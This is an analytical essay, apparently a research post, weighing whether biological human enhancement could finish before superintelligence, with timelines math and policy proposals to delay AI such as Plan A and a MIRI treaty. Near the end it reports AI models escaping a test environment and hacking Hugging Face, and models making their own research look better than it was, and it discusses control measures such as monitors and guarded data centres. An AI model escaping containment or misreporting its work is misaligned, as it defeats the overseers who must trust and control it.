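Human trials of AI-designed drugs show that speeding up early research can do little to shorten the total development time. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a new target for a disease that scars the lungs, then took about 18 months to produce a drug candidate, later named rentosertib. The first trial results suggesting that it helps patients came out about four years later, from a study of 71 people. No drug discovered or designed by AI had full approval in the United States by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, with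 a decision due in early 2027, though people dispute how much of the work AI did. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, warn against treating rhetoric about curing disease as a substitute for results.

These drugs entered development when AI was much weaker, so they are poor evidence about the drugs that today's models might design. Trials have changed less. According to FDA figures cited by AIAIAI.FYI, Phase 1 tests safety in 20 to 100 people and takes several months. Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works and takes up to two years. Phase 3 compares the drug with alternatives in 300 to 3,000 people and takes one to four years. About 70% of drugs pass the first phase, 33% the second and 25 to 30% the third, so about 6 or 7% pass all three.

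AI could save more time by reducing failures than by designing candidates faster. At those pass rates, a developer needs about eleven candidates for an even chance of at least one success, assuming they fail independently. If better predictions doubled the Phase 2 pass rate, about five would be enough. That would save many years for a developer that can afford only one trial at a time, but would save money and hardly any time for one that can test all eleven at once.

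AI would shorten the wait most for treatments for adults, since nobody has to grow up before they work. Amodei lists more selective gene editing, better control of stem cells and improved implants among the advances AI might bring. A treatment with a large effect could plausibly get through human trials in about two years, but researchers would first have to design it, which may take several discoveries. Amodei is very uncertain whether AI could find a way to make the adult brain as changeable as a child's. He expects whole brain emulation to take longer than the 5 to 10 years his predictions cover, even with powerful AI.

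Approval depends on officials and legislators as much as on science. AI can write an application in a day and help officials read it, but it can't make a parliament repeal a ban on editing embryos.

### Waiting for children to grow up

A personal AI tutor might bring a gifted teenager to the frontier of a field a few years early, shortening the usual 20 to 25 years from birth to research. AI couldn't speed up brain development in the same way, because cells divide, move into place, form connections and lose many of them again in a fixed order, with each step building on the one before. The later steps also depend on what the child has seen and done.

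Researchers could look for a drug that makes children mature faster, but it would be a second experimental treatment. The only way to find out whether it harmed the adult mind would be to wait for treated children to become adults, so the first group would save no time for anyone who wanted to see the results before treating more children.

The safety of heritable changes raises a similar problem. Comparing ten treated children with ten others would almost certainly reveal a gain as large as 30 IQ points, although tests at age five predict adult intelligence only roughly. Detecting rare harms would take far more children. If 300 were born and none had a serious problem, the true rate of serious problems could still be as high as 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 children, none with a serious problem.

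Studying more children would not reveal late-appearing harms any sooner. Schizophrenia usually begins in early adulthood, infertility may go unnoticed until someone tries to have a child, and dementia mostly comes after 65. The COVID vaccine trials are a poor precedent because the virus was spreading so fast that researchers could compare infections in the vaccine and placebo groups within months. Amodei notes in a footnote that even if AI doubled the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years, people might not know by then that it had worked.

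Some long-term evidence already exists, however. Millions of living adults carry the variants that embryo selection would favour, and databases such as UK Biobank record their health into old age. AI could search those records for harms that appear late in life, without waiting for children born through embryo selection to grow old. This would test the long-term safety of ordinary embryo selection fairly well, but not that of the stronger germline methods.

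A society in a hurry could skip some of the waiting by accepting more risk. The children would bear most of that risk without having agreed to it, and a visible disaster among the first few hundred could end the programme. The society would still have to wait for the children to become researchers.

### Would AI limited to biology be enough?

Some biological AI is clearly unable to take over AI research. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can't write software or plan an experiment. Tools like it are also still the best at some jobs. Faisal reports that OpenAI's best internal model scored 0.38 at predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while the specialised ESMFold2 scored 0.93.

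But such tools mostly speed up design, which saves less than three years of the 21.5 in the table. Amodei says explicitly that he means AI as a "virtual biologist", not as a tool for analysing data. It would choose the experiments, direct the people or robots who carry them out and invent new methods.

A system that can do this needs to read papers, write code, work out why an experiment failed and decide what to try next. AI research requires the same skills. GPT-6.2 designed its proteins with reasoning and general-purpose code, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents a related model as the state of the art in both software engineering and science. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that another general model excelled at reproducing published AI tools for biology, and building such tools is a kind of AI research.

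Training a general model further on biology probably wouldn't remove this overlap. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* describes a frontier reasoning model adapted for the life sciences, and that adaptation doesn't require removing the model's ability to program. A developer could try to leave AI research out of the training data, but modern biology depends so heavily on programming and statistics that a model without those skills would be bad at biology.

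It would be more practical to limit how capable AI may become and what people may use it for, whatever its subject. Governments could stop at roughly today's models, combine them with specialised tools and allow their use in biology. Those models couldn't run a whole AI research project alone in Epoch AI's experiment, so this would not require fully automated AI research. Governments would still have to keep them out of AI laboratories, since METR thinks AI has already helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic. How much the models would speed up biology is uncertain, but somewhere between the two right-hand columns of the table seems a reasonable guess, because they can both plan experiments and design molecules but still need people to catch their mistakes.

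AI for biology has its own dangers. Chan and colleagues observe that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine has to be manufactured and given to each person. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind only to organisations it has approved, partly because of such risks. If a halt on general AI encouraged everyone to build biological AI, similar restrictions on access would be needed.

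Such a limit would rule out the much faster biology that Amodei describes. His powerful AI is better than a Nobel Prize winner at programming as well as biology, and it runs as millions of copies, so it could take over AI research as soon as it existed. His 5 to 10 years of rapid biology would therefore begin at about the same time as the takeoff. Biologists could count on all of those years before superintelligence only if AI developers stopped at powerful AI.

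## Under which speeds is there enough time?

A biological method produces better researchers in time only if

development + growing up + useful work ≤ timeline + explosion + policy delay.

Every term is a number of years, and both sides start from late 2026.

Development is the time until a method is safe and strong enough to use on more than a handful of people. Growing up is the time from then until those people can do research, which is zero if they are already adults. Useful work is the time they need to finish the work the plan depends on, such as solving the alignment problem. On the right-hand side, the timeline is the time until AI research is fully automated, and the explosion is the time from then until superintelligence. Any policy delay adds to both.

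The time on the right-hand side ends at superintelligence because advocates want the work finished before superintelligence exists. Anyone who thinks people could lose control of AI sooner would use a shorter length for the explosion.

### A worked example

All the inputs in this table are assumptions. The fast explosion lasts one year and the slow one 15, and both start in three years.

| Method | Years needed | Policy delay needed if AI is fast (3 + 1 = 4 years) | Policy delay needed if AI is slow (3 + 15 = 18 years) |
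|---|---|---|---|
| Germline (8 + 20 + 5) | 33 | 29 | 15 |
| Adult (12 + 0 + 5) | 17 | 13 | 0 |
| Germline, with AI speeding up development | 29¼ | About 25 | About 11 |
| Adult, with AI speeding up development | 10¼ | About 6 | 0 |

In the lower two rows, AI makes development four times as fast from year 3 onward. The five years of development left for the germline method then take one and a quarter years, and the nine years left for the adult method take two and a quarter.

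These assumptions are optimistic about biology. Eight years might be enough for a first birth from stem-cell eggs, but repeated selection would probably take longer. Twelve years for an adult method assumes that someone finds one that works. A fourfold speed-up is also optimistic, since the repeated-selection project in the earlier table became only about 1.6 times as fast even with AI helping in the laboratory and with approval. With a 1.6-fold speed-up, the germline method would need a delay of about 27 or 13 years, and the adult method would need about 10 years or none.

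Even so, the germline route always needs a policy delay. Better AI can't shorten that delay much, because 25 of the 33 years are spent growing up and working. If AI finished the development instantly in year 3, the delay needed would still be 24 or 10 years. Embryo selection with today's technology skips development and still takes 25 years, for a much smaller gain. AI can shorten the adult route far more, because development takes up most of its total time.

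The five years of useful work may be the least reliable input. *The benefit of intervening sooner* (tsvibt, 2022) uses a simple model in which amplified researchers need to get through ten successive stages of inquiry, averaging two years each. With 20 years of work instead of five, the germline route takes 48 years and the adult route 32. The adult route then needs a policy delay of 14 years even if AI is slow and gives biology no help.

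Assuming zero years of growing up may be too optimistic, even for adults. In his later *FAQ*, tsvibt suggests that someone whose brain had changed might need months or years to develop the new ways of thinking the change made possible.

### The years when AI can help

A shorter explosion leaves fewer years in total and shortens the period in which AI can speed up biology but is not yet superhuman. In the example, this period begins in year 3 and lasts as long as the explosion.

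If AI progress is fast, biologists get one year of AI help and do four years' worth of development in it. With the three years before, that makes seven years of development. The germline method needs eight and the adult method needs twelve, so neither is ready when superintelligence arrives.

If AI progress is slow, both methods are ready within two and a half years of the start of the helpful period. Adults treated at that point have nearly 13 years to work before superintelligence arrives. The first germline children would be about 13 years old by then.

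The fast-AI figures in the lower half of the table therefore assume that governments let AI reach the level where it speeds up biology fourfold, and then hold it there. If they stopped it earlier, biology would continue at its usual pace and the figures in the upper half would apply. Stopping later saves almost seven years for the adult method and almost four for the germline one, but it also means spending years with AI that could take over AI research as soon as anyone allowed it to.

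*AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts, includes such a delay. The American and Chinese governments put off superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, in notes on a podcast episode about the scenario, write that AI pauses in the mid-2030s at a level that beats top human experts. By the table's figures, a method for enhancing adults, with AI's help, would fit into the roughly 13 years between now and 2040. A child conceived in January 2027 would be 12 by then. The group gives a plan like this a 5 to 20% chance of happening.

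A long helpful period might also happen without any policy. A commenter on tsvibt's FAQ expects AI systems to begin building their own successors in about 2031, but thinks they will learn deep new skills only as quickly as they can train new models, so many years could pass before they learned to improve themselves quickly. tsvibt found this partly plausible but thought it was a strange middle ground, since software that could really do everything humanity does should be able to do it much faster. If the commenter is right, methods for enhancing adults would benefit most.

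### Can a distant timeline make up for a fast explosion?

A year before the explosion counts as much as a year during it. Suppose AI couldn't do all AI research until late 2059. Parents could use a germline method from late 2034, and their children could grow up and work for five years before the explosion began. Whether the explosion then took a year or a week would make little difference to the plan.

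The programme would have to start decades before anyone knew whether it was necessary. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that once an intelligence explosion is under way, people won't have time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. A government that waited for clear signs of a fast explosion before starting with embryos would be about 30 years too late.

If AI research is automated later, the explosion might also be slower. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* predicts a slower takeoff if full automation takes until about 2045 than if it comes soon, and suggests that people might be able to use large amounts of human-level AI labour during that takeoff. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* adds that AGI in 2035 or 2045 instead of 2027 would allow 8 to 18 more years of science, perhaps with help from AI at around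 its current level. But 2045 is only about 19 years away, so without help from AI, the germline route would still need the explosion to last 14 years.

Many experts expect timelines of this length. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. It defined AGI as a commercial AI system that does at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical job better than nine out of ten professionals, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047.

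Linear interpolation between the experts' figures gives a roughly 50% chance that AGI arrives before late 2059. The germline route in the table would therefore have about an even chance of finishing first without any policy delay. This is the most favorable of the forecasts for germline methods.

However, the panel has a poor recent record. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability. When the survey opened, the longest tasks AI could complete at that reliability took 1.5 hours. Before it closed three weeks later, METR had measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

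An earlier round of forecasts missed by more. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year over 15 years. AI had solved one of these problems little more than a year later, by the time Patel compared AI research with mathematics in November 2026.

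The pattern extends beyond this panel. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. What they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

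People who are wrong about the next 18 months could still be right about 2050 if the last obstacles to AGI turn out to be the hard ones. But these short-term errors all underestimate progress, so it would be unwise to plan around an even chance that AGI is more than 30 years away.

### The reply to "AGI is coming too soon"

In the FAQ, tsvibt responds to the objection that germline methods are too slow to matter. He grants that they are almost useless if AGI comes within 15 years, and by the table's figures they need more than 30. But he argues that nobody should be more than about 80% confident that AGI will come within 15 years, and that the work is worth doing even for people who think it probably will.

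His case against confidence starts from his view that current AI gets most of its abilities by copying what people have written, so it is skilled roughly where plenty of human examples exist. People still need far fewer examples to learn something than AI does, and they are better at coming up with new concepts. If copying explains most of the recent rise in AI's abilities, the rise is weak evidence that researchers have found most of the ideas AGI requires. Using AI in AI research doesn't change his view much either, because he believes the most important research was never held up by coding.

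An earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, argues against the intuition that AGI must be near because nothing obvious stands in its way. tsvibt writes that bridges don't hold weight just because nothing prevents them from doing so. Kokotajlo had objected that growing things often succeed unless something blocks them, and that animal breeders, for example, get results without understanding the biology. tsvibt replies that breeders select from genes that evolution has already refined, while AI researchers have no such stock of refined minds to start from.

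Ord, who studied the shape of an intelligence explosion, also warns against false confidence. The mistakes he lists in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* include treating AI research as mere programming, ignoring experts who disagree, and remembering a forecaster's central date but forgetting the error bars.

In the rest of the reply, tsvibt asks whether a person would rather be the 3,000th to work on AI safety, the 300th on AI regulation or the third on speeding up human intelligence amplification. Each donor may reasonably conclude that AGI will probably come before amplification and give to something else. But if all donors reason this way without checking what the others fund, almost nobody will fund amplification, which would matter if they were wrong. He therefore wants people to think of their efforts as parts of one shared portfolio.

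He also asks what a pause in AI development is for. If nobody makes progress towards a lasting solution during a pause, it only postpones the danger. If amplification is the lasting solution, finishing it a year sooner is worth exactly as much as making the pause a year longer, because taking a year off the left side of the inequality has the same effect as adding a year to the right.

To put a value on that year, tsvibt multiplies the number of years saved by the yearly chance that AGI arrives around the time when the work would finish. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it comes between years 40 and 50 is then

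0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ = about 5%.

If AGI would otherwise cause disaster, having a way to prevent it by year 40 instead of year 50 lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the reduction is about 1 point.

These gains are real, but the starting probability is small. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the chance that it still hasn't arrived after 33 years is 18%. At 10% a year, it is 3%. Under tsvibt's 2022 model of ten research stages, a germline method ready in eight years would have about a 9% chance of leading to a solution in time at the 5% rate, and under 1% at the 10% rate.

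Many people who accept short timelines conclude that funding should go to adult methods rather than germline ones. tsvibt agrees in principle, and says he would probably join a Manhattan Project-scale effort to enhance adults. Without one, he doubts that adult methods would be quicker. Germline researchers can learn which genes matter from people already alive and can test most of their tools in animals. Researchers who try a new treatment on an adult volunteer may wait a year for a single result, and animal tests can show whether the treatment is safe but not whether it improves human reasoning. The work could take decades of successive experiments.

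A commenter replied that adult methods still give results much sooner than children do. That is true of any single experiment, but tsvibt has a good point about the number of experiments. If an adult method took 25 years to develop instead of 12, the adult route would take 30 years, only three fewer than the germline route. The adult route would still gain more from AI, taking 13½ years if development went four times as fast from year 3. The case for adult methods therefore depends largely on having a helpful period.

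### What germline work is worth at 90% and at 40%

Suppose a germline programme would lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points if it finished before AGI, and by nothing otherwise. Suppose also that spending the same resources on AI safety research would lower the risk by 2 points, no matter when AGI came.

If there is a 90% chance that AGI comes too early, the germline programme has an expected value of 0.1 × 10 = 1 point, half as much as safety research. If the chance is 40%, its expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, three times as much as safety research. The two are equal at 80%. That break-even point depends entirely on the invented values of 10 points for the programme and 2 for safety research, but the programme is worth six times as much at 40% as at 90% whatever values are used. A donor who dismisses the programme because AGI will "probably" come first hasn't considered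 the most important number, which is how probable that is.

Even at 90%, the portfolio argument can support some germline work. If each doubling of the number of safety researchers lowers the risk by 2 points, adding 100 people to 3,000 would lower it by about 0.1 points. If 100 people working on germline engineering could achieve even a tenth of what the whole programme would, they would also lower the risk by an expected 0.1 points. These people might not have to come from safety research, since another commenter points out that many talented geneticists would be unlikely to work on AI anyway.

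A reply to *Broad Timelines* argues instead that most people should concentrate on short timelines even if long ones are possible, because worlds where AGI comes soon are more dangerous, fewer people are ready for them, and planning is easier when less will have changed. This is persuasive for someone who could do either kind of work. tsvibt answers that if AGI is five years away and alignment is hard, few plans would succeed.

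It isn't clear how much AI timelines hold back germline work. One commenter on the FAQ thinks they have almost no effect, because law and stigma had already stopped nearly everyone. tsvibt disagrees, and says tens of people have told him that short timelines are a main reason they doubt germline work would help.

### Does the evidence of late 2026 support his doubts?

Part of tsvibt's case has held up. Another commenter complained that his fullest arguments date from 2023 and 2025, before AI began to prove new theorems and find serious security flaws. In reply, tsvibt said he had never expressed much doubt that AI could do those things. He doubts its ability to form new concepts and exercise research judgement, and Epoch AI's models did fail when they had to invent their own training method.

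His view of AI's role in AI research has held up less well. If AI helped only with work that was not the bottleneck, Anthropic's models should have kept improving at about the same rate. Instead, the pace roughly doubled, and METR judges that AI was the main reason. Lorica cautions that this may not hold for messier work, but a company that can test twice as many good ideas also has a better chance of finding the ideas that are still missing.

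Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's effect on progress is already five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. One of their simpler methods extends Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does and gives late 2027 as the date when an AI makes human AI researchers unnecessary. Such extrapolations could easily be wrong by several years, but the germline route would finish without a policy delay only if they were wrong by decades or the explosion were very slow. Even Erdil's median date for full automation, 2040, is 19 years before the germline route in the table would finish.

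The evidence supports a 90% chance that AGI will come too early for germline methods much better than it supports a 40% chance, and an estimate above 90% would be defensible. Some probability on a very long timeline is still reasonable, because current methods could stall and nobody knows how long finding a missing idea would take.

At such high probabilities, more of the value of germline work comes from the chance that governments delay AI. The table keeps the 10-point programme and adds a one in ten chance that governments would delay AI long enough for the programme to finish.

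| Chance that AGI comes too early without a policy delay | Expected value with no chance of a delay | Expected value with a 10% chance of a long enough delay |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6 points | 6.4 points |
| 90% | 1 point | 1.9 points |
| 99% | 0.1 points | 1.1 points |

Someone at 40% can support germline work without thinking much about policy. For someone at 99%, the first table implies that about nine tenths of the work's value depends on governments delaying superintelligence by 11 to 29 years, so the ten-year delay in *AI 2040* would not be enough.

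## Could AI progress be slowed for long enough?

In the worked example, the germline route needs a policy delay of 11 to 29 years and the adult route up to 13. The possible delay depends first on which countries take part. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China both stopped but other countries continued, one of them would probably catch up in a couple of years. A delay long enough for human enhancement therefore requires both governments to take part, and some way to hold the rest of the world to the same rules.

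### Plan A

The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In this scenario, superintelligence is about a year away in 2029, when the American and Chinese governments make a deal and delay it until 2040.

Neither government trusts the other, so each has to be able to check what the other is doing. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how this would work in *Introducing Plan A*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The governments take joint control of the few factories that make AI chips and locate the chips that already exist. Most of these are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records can help trace the rest. The plan estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The chips then go to licensed data centres, where each country's inspectors can see what the other is training.

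Companies have to publish all their AI research, which lets dozens of them catch up with the leaders and makes looking for new algorithms less profitable. AI keeps improving, mainly through bigger training runs, under a ceiling that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s the governments halt this progress at about the level of top human experts and set huge numbers of AI systems to work on alignment. They allow superintelligence only when they are confident in the results.

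The authors prefer this to a complete shutdown mainly because they expect any deal to break down eventually. Alexander cites the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades but fell apart over Ukraine, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. If governments shut AI down and the deal then collapsed, they would be roughly back where they started. Under Plan A, they would at least have the alignment research that AI had done in the meantime.

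One of the authors estimates a 35 to 40% risk that such a deal would dissolve or stop working properly within five years. If the risk stayed constant, the deal would have about a 40% chance of lasting ten years but only a 5 to 8% chance of lasting 30. The 30-year figure may be too pessimistic, since a deal that survives its first few years might become more stable.

Alexander lists other reasons not to wait too long. A government could use hidden chips to build dangerous AI, and better chips and algorithms would make such projects easier. The world would also spend longer exposed to dangers that AI might help reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

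In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of Plan A's authors calls a shutdown a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz's survey of responses, quotes Soares, who prefers a shutdown. Soares calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, but doubts it would work as written. He hopes that trying it would produce evidence alarming enough to persuade world leaders to shut AI down.

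### What if the deal collapsed?

Plan A would make a later intelligence explosion much faster. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* says that the world's stock of compute would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that ten times the compute makes a software intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase would therefore make it about 5² = 25 times as fast, and a ten-thousandfold increase about 5⁴ = 625 times. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040.

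The last figure is hard to take literally, because it extrapolates a rough rule across four orders of magnitude, and Ord's argument about generation times suggests that the rounds of improvement can't get that short. But even two weeks would be too short for governments to negotiate a new agreement.

Plan A relies on a threat to prevent this. The US puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China can easily destroy them, and China puts its own in Canada, within easy reach of the US. If one country breaks the deal, the other destroys its data centres.

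Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat. The government would expect to lose its own data centres in return, and probably the factories and robots that most of its economy would by then depend on. The cheater might also have already copied its new AI somewhere safe. Plan A needs a country that is willing to strike first, whereas nuclear deterrence works because countries are afraid to do so.

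Forethought leans towards the opposite approach of banning new chip factories and data centres while letting software improve slowly. If that went badly, governments could switch to adding chips, whereas they would find it very hard to destroy chips that everyone had come to rely on. The drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware, and that AI made more capable by new algorithms may be harder to understand than AI that is just bigger.

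### Longer halts

Scher and colleagues, who like Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose a treaty that would halt AI progress before AI can automate AI research, and keep it halted for decades if necessary. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so new training runs of that size would be banned. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (16 cost about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI.

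Restrictions would end when alignment researchers had a record of success over several years and broadly agreed on methods that work for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues thought the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it straight away, but warned that delay would make it harder to enforce. Once AI could do a substantial part of AI research, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. METR's finding that AI has already helped double the pace at Anthropic suggests this point may be close.

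One critic of Plan A, who also worked on it, prefers either a shutdown of more than 25 years or a variant called Plan A*, in which researchers can keep improving algorithms but governments keep compute scarce enough to make progress slow. The critic thinks this variant could gain 15 to 30 years by itself in many possible futures.

Another commenter would go further and have countries destroy many of the world's AI chips, the factories that make them and the specialised machines those factories need. If the deal then collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again, which would give them time to negotiate another deal. Scher and colleagues considered a similar measure, but chose a milder treaty that keeps today's AI available.

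| Proposal | Hoped-for delay | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| The US stops alone | About 6 months | A Chinese company catches up |
| The US and China stop, with no enforcement elsewhere | A couple of years | Another country catches up |
| Plan A | 10 years | The deal collapses, or a secret project succeeds |
| Strict limits on compute (Plan A*) | 15–30 years | Better algorithms |
| Halt under MIRI's treaty | Potentially decades | Loss of political support, secret projects or a new kind of AI |
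| Dismantling the chip industry | As long as the deal lasts, plus 10–20 years | Countries rebuild it |

### How better algorithms erode a compute limit

A limit on compute holds AI back only if researchers can't find ways to build equally capable AI with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. Suppose that dangerous AI would need 1,000 times as much compute as the law allows. At that rate, it would need 1,000 ÷ 3ⁿ times the legal limit after n years, so the legal amount would be enough after about 6.3 years.

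The table shows how long different margins would last.

| Yearly gain from better algorithms | Thousandfold margin | Millionfold margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3 years | 6 years |
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 12.6 years |
| 1.5-fold | 17 years | 34 years |
| 1.25-fold | 31 years | 62 years |

With a thousandfold margin, a 15-year delay is possible only if algorithms improve no more than about 1.6-fold a year, and a 30-year delay only if they improve no more than about 1.3-fold. Both rates are far slower than the threefold estimate, let alone the tenfold one that Epoch AI now favours.

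Governments could lower the limit every year, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. Eventually ordinary home computers would be dangerous. Scher and colleagues aren't sure anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at the rate of threefold a year.

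MIRI's treaty therefore restricts algorithm research as well as compute. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs use only approved methods.

A compute limit would also slow improvements in algorithms, because researchers need chips for experiments and some ideas help only in large models. One commenter on Plan A claims that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is roughly right, the limit could last much longer than six years. But the best evidence for this claim comes from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues on models far smaller than today's.

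The same unknown determines how fast a software intelligence explosion would be. If software can't improve much without more compute, a compute limit could last for decades, but a software explosion would be unlikely anyway. If software can improve quickly on a fixed number of chips, the explosion would be fast and the limit would soon stop working, even though this is the case where people would need it most.

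### Secret projects

The plan estimates that a government that cheats would hide about 1.5% of its chips, and that it would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion with the hidden chips.

That calculation also depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they improved threefold a year, the hidden chips could do as much after four years as all the country's chips could when the deal began. At 1.5-fold a year, this would take more than ten years. Plan A also requires companies to publish their research, so a secret project could use every improvement that anyone else found. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, has conceded on a podcast that slowing progress in algorithms would depend mostly on regulation, because having to publish wouldn't discourage researchers enough.

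Under a shutdown, a secret project would have fewer legal competitors. One of the plan's authors worries that 100,000 hidden chips would matter little in Plan A but might give a government a real advantage if the rest of the world had dismantled its chips. The commenter who proposed dismantling the industry disagrees. AI chips tend to fail after about five years of use, and a cheating government would have nowhere to buy more. Spies would probably find the project, and other countries would bomb it. Even if the project produced very capable AI, the AI would have to build robots and factories in a world where they were easy to notice.

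Much of this is guesswork. But stopping chip production has an advantage, because the chips that secret projects already have would wear out unless those projects found ways to make them last.

### What would the extra years be for?

Plan A uses the delay to have human-level AI work on alignment, whereas supporters of human enhancement would use it to wait for more capable people.

The first plan needs fewer years because AI systems don't have to grow up and developers can copy them millions of times. In Alexander's scenario, tens of billions of researcher-years go into alignment during the about five years after AI reaches the level of top experts.

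Plan A assumes that people can control these systems even if they aren't aligned, by keeping them in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying one out would take decades. AI from other companies and countries would watch everything these systems do and report anything suspicious to people. The plan also assumes that AI at this level can solve alignment, and that people can recognise a correct solution.

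All these assumptions are doubtful. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Plan A's data centres would be far more secure, but the AI inside them would be more capable too. In Epoch AI's experiment, models made their own research look better than it was, which would be a serious problem if people relied on them to judge whether superintelligence was safe.

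Scher and colleagues argue that the first human-level systems may not be able to solve alignment quickly, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to use. Soares expects people working with AI to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer may be that modern methods can't produce safe superintelligence at all, and he doubts that people who had spent years preparing to build it would listen.

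Waiting for enhanced people avoids the need to build AI at that level. The main drawback is the time it takes, because the deal could collapse in any year. By the estimate above, a deal would have only about a 10% chance of lasting the 25 years that a germline programme might need.

### Why does the shutdown scenario leave out human enhancement?

Plan A comes with a short alternative scenario, Plan S, in which governments shut down AI development. A reader asked why it didn't include human enhancement.

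One author replied that Plan S was only a sketch with an open ending. He also thought enhancement mattered less than its supporters believe. He said society could prepare for superintelligence in other ways, such as making developers prove that their AI is safe, improving public debate or developing reliable lie detectors. Enhanced people, he added, might also race to build superintelligence, and do it faster. He said the subject puts many readers off, so he would have raised it only if he thought it was important.

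The reader found most of these alternatives much weaker, because humanity might be further from solving alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. In that case, better debate and lie detectors wouldn't be enough. The reader also understood that the authors preferred Plan A partly because they didn't see what people would do differently with the extra time in a shutdown, and replied that people would use it for human enhancement.

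The author then realised that he had pictured a small group of very gifted children, while the reader seemed to mean raising the whole population's IQ by 3 SD. He thought the population-wide change would take at least 40 years, because most parents would wait to see how the first children turned out. He considered it very unlikely even within 60 years.

The author's estimate is a good argument against relying on a change in the whole population, but a weaker one against relying on the small group, which would need about 33 years in the worked example. That is too long for Plan A, in which superintelligence arrives in 2040, but a shutdown of more than 25 years might be long enough. The researcher who lost confidence in editing adult brains similarly said in the same discussion that germline methods belong in any scenario that lasts as long as Plan S.

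### Politics in late 2026

No law or treaty yet limits how fast companies may improve AI, but more people in the industry now want governments to be able to set such limits. In June, Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's view that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). They asked Washington to support international work on the tools that a slowdown would need. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet, as Fortune (2026) points out.

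In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must slow down because the work of preventing risks needed time to keep up with AI's capabilities. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reports that he hoped for "even an extra year or two" to spend on alignment before AI reaches critical levels.

Amodei wants outside evaluators inside every leading AI company, and Altman quickly promised to accept them at OpenAI. Amodei also wants the US government to let AI companies agree on safety standards without breaking antitrust law, and to seek agreement with authoritarian governments so that their companies don't speed up while American ones slow down. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for legislation. An extra year or two could be valuable for alignment research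 but would hardly help plans for biological human enhancement.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned this. Such an agreement would cover the use of AI in war, not the pace of its development.

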